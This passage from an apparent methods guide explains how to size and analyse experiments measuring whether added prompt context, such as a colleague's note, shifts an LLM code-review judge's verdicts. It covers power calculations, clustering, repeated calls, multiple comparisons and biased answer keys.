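In the code-review example, 42 of 200 verdicts changed, so d is 0.21. For a five-point change, δ is 0.05 and

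N = 7.85 × (0.21 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 652

The team would therefore need about 650 works, more than three times as many as it tested. The table shows how the required number depends on d.

| Share of verdicts that change between right and wrong | Works needed to detect a 5-point change | Smallest change that 200 works can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 | 6.1 points |
| 15% | about 460 | 7.5 points |
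| 21% | about 650 | 8.9 points |
| 30% | about 930 | 10.6 points |

A test of 200 works can still detect smaller changes, but it will miss them more than one time in five. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) reports a similar limit for comparing two ways of choosing video frames. When 35 of 200 answers differed, the smallest reliably detectable change was 8.3 points.

The team has to estimate d before the test, from a pilot with perhaps 50 or 100 works. Because this estimate is rough, the team should plan for a somewhat higher value. It should base δ on the loss of accuracy that would matter to it, not on the change it saw in the pilot.

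Many power calculators are designed for two separate groups of works, and adapting their output to paired data is risky. In Kotawala's example, comparing 65% with 60% accuracy requires 1,028 pairs. With three of five common tools and formulas, a user who takes the size of one group and applies the usual correction for correlation gets 515, about half the number needed.

Related works also add less information than the same number of unrelated works. If the 650 code changes come from only ten projects, the reviewer may repeat the same mistake throughout a project. When Kotawala allowed for such similarity within subjects on a large benchmark, the number of neighbouring pairs of models that the benchmark could not reliably rank rose from four of nine to six. The team should therefore draw works from many sources and calculate its confidence intervals by resampling whole projects rather than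 single changes.

Repeated calls can reduce the number of works needed, but only by removing noise. Let Vw be the variance of the true shift between works, Vc the variance from randomness in the calls, and r the number of calls per work in each condition. For a score averaged over n works, the variance of the estimated shift is

(Vw + Vc ÷ r) ÷ n

The variance never falls below Vw ÷ n, however large r is. For a fixed number of calls, it is lowest when each call goes to a different work. Repeats still make sense when people have to label the works, because one more label may cost far more than several more calls.

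### Common errors

Counting repeated calls as independent works can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Kapetanovic and colleagues avoided this by resampling texts instead of calls for their confidence intervals. If the code-review team made five calls for each of its 200 works and treated the 1,000 calls as separate works, it might count 150 harmful flips and 60 helpful ones. McNemar's test would then give a p-value below one in a million, when it should be 0.008 for 200 works.

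A single run can also mislead, because a chance result may not recur. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had to withdraw two claims that rested on the first of three runs. The team should decide in advance how many runs to make and how to combine their results, so that nobody can stop after a favourable one.

Testing many items of background increases the chance of a false positive. If a team tests five harmless items separately with a significance threshold of 0.05, it has about a 23% chance of finding at least one false effect. Dividing the threshold by five brings that chance below 5%.

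When two fields change at once, as the earlier score and attempt number did in Kapetanovic and colleagues' prompt, the test can't show which one caused the effect. If a team's system always inserts both fields, it is reasonable to test them as a block, since the reviewer will see them together. But the team can't then conclude that deleting the score alone would solve the problem. Separating the effects takes four versions of the prompt: one with only the score, one with only the attempt number, one with both and one with neither. Comparing these would also show whether the two fields reinforce each other.

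An answer key from another judge model can reverse the result. Suppose the model that supplies the key is also given the colleague's note and, as a result, gets 10 of the 30 works wrong where the reviewer's verdict became wrong. The key then marks the reviewer's original verdicts on those 10 works as errors and the changed ones as corrections. The count becomes 20 harmful flips and 22 helpful ones, so a nine-point loss looks like a one-point gain. Kumar and colleagues used programs to check the output of their revision experiments for a similar reason, since a scoring model that shares the reviewer's errors would count those errors as improvements.

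Hiding the note from the scoring model removes this bias but doesn't make the model accurate. Guerra and colleagues had four open models rate answers already known to be right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, the right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the models also had the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A team that must use a model for part of its key should first run this kind of check on works whose quality it already knows.

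Finally, verdicts can shift without becoming less accurate. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measures how often typing errors and similar noise change a judge's decision, and notes that this rate measures the judge's stability, not whether either decision was right. In the code-review example, the pass rate fell by 21 points but accuracy fell by only 9, because 12 of the 42 new rejections were correct.

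The effect on accuracy also depends on the mix of acceptable and flawed works. The note led the reviewer to reject 30 more of every 100 acceptable changes and 12 more of every 100 flawed ones. If only 20 of the 200 changes had been acceptable, the same behaviour would have produced about 6 harmful flips and 22 helpful ones, and accuracy would have risen by 8 points even though the reviewer was just as easily influenced. A team should therefore report results separately for acceptable and flawed works, and use a realistic mix to estimate the note's effect on accuracy in practice.
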